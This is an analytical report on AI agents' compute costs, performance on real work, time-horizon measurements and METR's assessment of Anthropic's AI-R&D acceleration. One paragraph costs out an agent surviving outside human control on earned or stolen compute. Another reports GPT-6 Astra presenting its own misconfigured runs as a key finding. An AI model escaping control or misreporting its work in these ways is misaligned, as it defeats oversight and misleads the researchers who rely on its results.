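A leading laboratory has by far the most capacity. A data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. NVIDIA reports that GB300 chips can run 61,400 DeepSeek agents per megawatt, counting only the chips' own power. If half of such a site's power went to these chips, they could run about 34 million DeepSeek agents, or 0.6 to 3 million agents on a top model. That would be consistent with Amodei's claim of millions of copies only if the laboratory stopped using the site to train models and serve customers.

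Laboratories also pay less for each agent than their customers do. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's costs are about half what it charges. Laboratories' budgets are also large. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

At list prices of $4 to $10 per agent-hour, an ordinary company can run roughly 115 to 285 agents nonstop for $10 million a year. They would work as many hours as 480 to 1,200 full-time employees, but the company would still have to find enough work for them and check it. Most companies are therefore limited by their budgets long before they are limited by the global supply of chips.

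A small actor with rented or stolen computing can do a lot with far less money if the task is narrow. In a controlled test, the open model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At that price, $1 million pays for about a thousand attempts. Such an actor doesn't need to steal a leading model, because GLM 5.3 was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

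Running a large population of agents continuously is much harder, and the number that can run depends on the chips. A thousand GB300s could support 57,500 DeepSeek agents, but a thousand of the older H200s could support only about 1,400. The cost per token differs by up to tenfold, according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA sells the newer chips and did its own tuning of them for the agent benchmark, whereas Artificial Analysis set up the H200s and thinks they may be able to perform better. Even so, an actor limited to old hardware would get far fewer agents for the same money. A thousand H200s running the stolen weights of a top model might support only 25 to 120 agents.

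An agent trying to survive outside human control would need to earn $35,000 to $88,000 a year to run continuously at $4 to $10 an hour, although using an open model could reduce that considerably. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million tokens written, compared with $30 for GPT-5.5. An agent that stole computing power would not need income until the owner noticed, but the theft would be harder to hide if thousands of agents ran at once.

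## What agents deliver in real work

An agent that has to earn $35,000 a year needs paying customers. Nearly all the tests described so far begin with a clear instruction and end with a definite check, but much paid work has neither. A client may not know exactly what they want, the relevant facts may be in an old email or somebody's head, and it can take months to find out whether a decision was right.

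### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to a market test. It gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same client brief, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A sixfold increase in nine months is fast, although some of it may come from better harnesses, which the Center improved while testing the newer models.

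Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed this index and two similar ones for Epoch AI and found that the tasks were well defined and relatively self-contained. In that respect, freelance projects are still easier than most jobs. Brand and Burnham concluded that even high scores would not show that agents could take over a whole profession. Low scores are more informative, because an agent that fails when the brief and the files contain nearly everything it needs is unlikely to do better when it has to find out what the client left unsaid.

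### A shop run by Claude

An agent running a business has to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions, whereas its work on a freelance project ends at delivery. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic set the goal of making a profit, and Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. The shop lost money in the first phase, in spring 2025, partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to people who asked for them.

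Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025. The shop now ran on newer models, had software to track stock and costs, and had expanded to New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare. A second agent acted as chief executive, but it approved most requests for lenient treatment and did not help much. Set procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped more.

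People still restocked the shelves and got the agents out of awkward situations with customers, so the agents did not run the shop unsupervised during its months of trading. The customers were also unusually difficult, because many were Anthropic employees who enjoyed trying to trick the agents, and the models are now about a year old. The experiment is better evidence of how such a business goes wrong than of how well the best current agents would run one.

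### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, whose context it knows well. Mantell and Stewart reported in Epoch AI's newsletter that the tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather the context they needed and use the appropriate tools.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks that Epoch AI's staff set for AI agents. The staff graded the results against the requirements a human employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%.

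In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for an employee. The six included two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.

The October results show what was missing. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples:

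- **Research planning.** Models suggested promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.
- **A pilot experiment.** GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.
- **Graphic design.** Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a cluttered chart. A human designer given the same task made a simple, clear one.

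Astra's mistake is the most worrying of these for unsupervised research because it is harder to notice than a crash. The experiment finished and produced numbers, so a reviewer would have to ask why so many runs had returned nothing to find the fault. If no one did, later experiments could build on a result that came from a badly chosen setting.

Hong and colleagues stress that 65% does not mean models are 65% of the way to automating the work. The requirements they met may be the easier ones, and Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The output can still be useful. If a person needs four hours to do a task but only three to find and fix an agent's mistakes, using the agent saves an hour, though the person still has to supervise it.

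The average also leaves out some progress. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average will stay below 100% even as agents take over more of the work.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

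METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes two tasks that require the kind of judgement AI researchers need. In the first, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the second, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America reports. METR chose the goal in both cases, and people supplied the standard for judging the work.

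The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. A design can be useless to METR because it is flawed, repeats something METR already does, or answers a question that nobody at METR is asking. Avoiding the last two problems depends as much on hidden context about METR's needs as on judgement.

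Todd (2026) argues the opposite in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, saying that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, for two reasons. Checking is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer. Models that learn from easily checked work also get better at other work. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast.

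METR's result on designing evaluations can't settle this, because a score of zero doesn't show how quickly models are approaching their first success. The Remote Labor Index supports Todd, since human reviewers judge the work and scores have risen quickly. But an agent can't be trusted with a job until it is good enough, however fast it is improving, so the two years matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to leave agents unsupervised today.

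### Inventing a method and repairing small models

Research on AI itself is a harder test, because the agent has to come up with the idea as well as carry it out. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) described the first results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval. They chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They then asked agents that had never seen the paper on this technique to invent something that worked as well.

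The best attempt achieved 15% of the human-made technique's improvement, although the agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time on experiments. Owen and Bye answer the question in their title with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". The test so far covers only one technique, which its inventors published because it worked well. Most human researchers given the same assignment would probably fall short of that technique too.

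Agents did much better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues. The agents did alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. They reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

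The standard of comparison probably explains the difference between the two studies, since both gave agents a result they could measure. In InnovationEval, agents had to match a finished technique that was good enough to publish, while Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues compared ideas from people with methods that the agents had been able to try out. The alignment agents were also working on failures that researchers already understood well enough to measure, so they did not have to discover that a model was deceptive or decide what should count as deception.

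That makes the study good evidence that agents can take over the search for a remedy once people have defined the problem. It is weaker evidence about larger models, where the same failures may be harder to detect, and about failures that nobody can yet measure.

### What researchers at OpenAI and Google hand over

AI companies can observe how agents do on work their employees actually need, which no outside benchmark can measure. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

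OpenAI's researchers use agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. People still set the research priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. An agent may work alone for long stretches within a project that people direct throughout.

OpenAI published more detailed measurements in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This is compatible with September's claim about tasks of a few days, because the time a person needs is only a rough guide to a task's difficulty. An agent can succeed at some very long tasks and still fail at many short ones.

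But 46% is far lower than METR's results suggest. If the best models have an even chance of completing software tasks that take a working week, they should complete most tasks that take an afternoon.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development from start to finish. Agents were automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but that about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute.

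At most, the remaining 12% of changes count as unsupervised, because someone who approves a change without steering it or contributing to it is still supervising. A code change can also be tiny, so an agent that makes one alone has not necessarily worked alone for long.

Google's view of its progress may already have changed. On 29 November, The News International published an interview in which Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building later AI systems was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. That help can speed up research even if people still steer the same share of changes.

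### Horizons 33 to 41 times shorter

Naam used the data from OpenAI and Google to argue that charts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the horizons that METR's chart would predict for them. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times the one measured inside OpenAI and 41 times the one measured inside Google. Predictions from the AI Futures Project's original "AI 2027" scenario were 111 and 114 times the measured horizons.

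Naam's ratios imply roughly these 80% horizons:

| Estimate | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal work | 12 minutes |
| Google's internal work | 9 minutes |
| Prediction for the same models | 6 to 7 hours |
| Prediction for the best models on 1 September 2026 | 26.7 hours |

The two kinds of horizon are not measurements of the same thing, however, and several differences between them push in the same direction.

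Part of the gap comes from using an 80% success rate. If OpenAI's 46% applies to a typical task of a little under three hours, and 12 minutes is the right 80% horizon, METR's logistic curve gives a 50% horizon of about two hours, with a slope β of about 0.6. A working week is about 20 times as long as this 50% horizon, so the gap is still very large. METR's own estimates are also less reliable at 80% than at 50%.

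METR measures a task's length by how long it takes contractors who have never seen the code, while OpenAI uses the time its own researchers would take. If a newcomer needed five times as long as a researcher who knew the project, a 12-minute task at OpenAI would be an hour-long task on METR's scale.

Then there are tasks that cannot succeed at all, an objection that Naam addresses in an addendum. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make an idea work that can't work. METR tries to keep such tasks out of its suite. If a share q of tasks is impossible, then

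overall success rate = (1 − q) × success rate on possible tasks

With q at 15%, an agent must succeed on 94% of the tasks that are possible to reach 80% overall. METR's first estimates for GPT-5 imply a logistic curve with a slope of 0.8. On that curve, a q of 15% makes the 80% horizon 5.7 times shorter and the 50% horizon 1.6 times shorter. If q were above 20%, an agent would have no 80% horizon, because it could not reach 80% overall at any task length.

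Together, a fivefold difference in human time and a 15% share of impossible tasks would shrink a 33-fold gap to about 1.2-fold. Modest differences in definition could therefore produce most of the gap, even if the agents were equally capable in both settings. The fivefold and 15% figures are invented, so this calculation doesn't show how much of the gap definitions actually explain.

The predictions are also weak because they rely on converting between two scales, and for recent models METR's scale depends on a few long tasks whose human completion times are mostly estimates. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that METR's original paper also listed five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones.

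Naam also finds that the internal horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. This is harder to explain by a difference in definitions, since a constant difference between two scales would leave the growth rates the same. But the set of internal tasks changes over time. OpenAI reported in September that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If researchers give better agents vaguer or harder work of the same length, the measured horizon will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

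So the comparison does not show that METR mismeasured its own tasks, but Naam is right about the practical question. Someone deciding what to delegate will encounter impossible requests and unwritten assumptions, and the agent would usually save an expert's time. For that decision, 12 minutes at 80% is a better guide than a day, at least at OpenAI.

### Anthropic's twofold acceleration

Another objection to Naam is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. Outsiders can't test this in the same way, because Anthropic has not published comparable data. But it did let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff from mid-August to late October 2026.

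In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to METR, Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess was that much of the acceleration came from using AI (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

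METR cautioned that the acceleration may apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not to messier work. It added that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger. METR's staff disagreed about parts of the evidence.

Readers can't assess most of that evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on the removed material. It also warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. The twofold figure is therefore the judgement of an independent group with unusually good access, but other researchers can't reproduce it.

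Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

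The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to be meaningful in research terms, but it matters for policy because Anthropic uses an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

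These data are better than those Anthropic offered earlier in the year. Its February report relied partly on a survey of staff about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate their work. METR (2026) considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but based its judgment on other evidence, including its own tests.

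Counting code gives a much larger number than either estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. Claude writes much of the code, while the engineer directs and reviews it.

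Doubling the speed of research does not require agents that work unsupervised. If agents take over a share f of the work and do it k times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/k)

If agents did 60% of the work six times as fast and people did the other 40% at their usual speed, the work would go twice as fast overall. By the same formula, the share that people keep limits further gains. Even if agents did their 60% instantly, the overall speed-up would be only 2.5 times. A tenfold speed-up would require agents to take over at least 90% of the work, including some of the decisions about what to try next and which results to believe.

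Chan and Huamani report that METR found AI can't yet make major contributions to the central parts of training a model without human help. But METR also found no shortage of computing power or data holding back Anthropic's progress, and it worries that the gains could compound as each model helps to build the next. Anthropic's researchers told METR of significant "signs of life" that suggest fully autonomous contributions could come soon.
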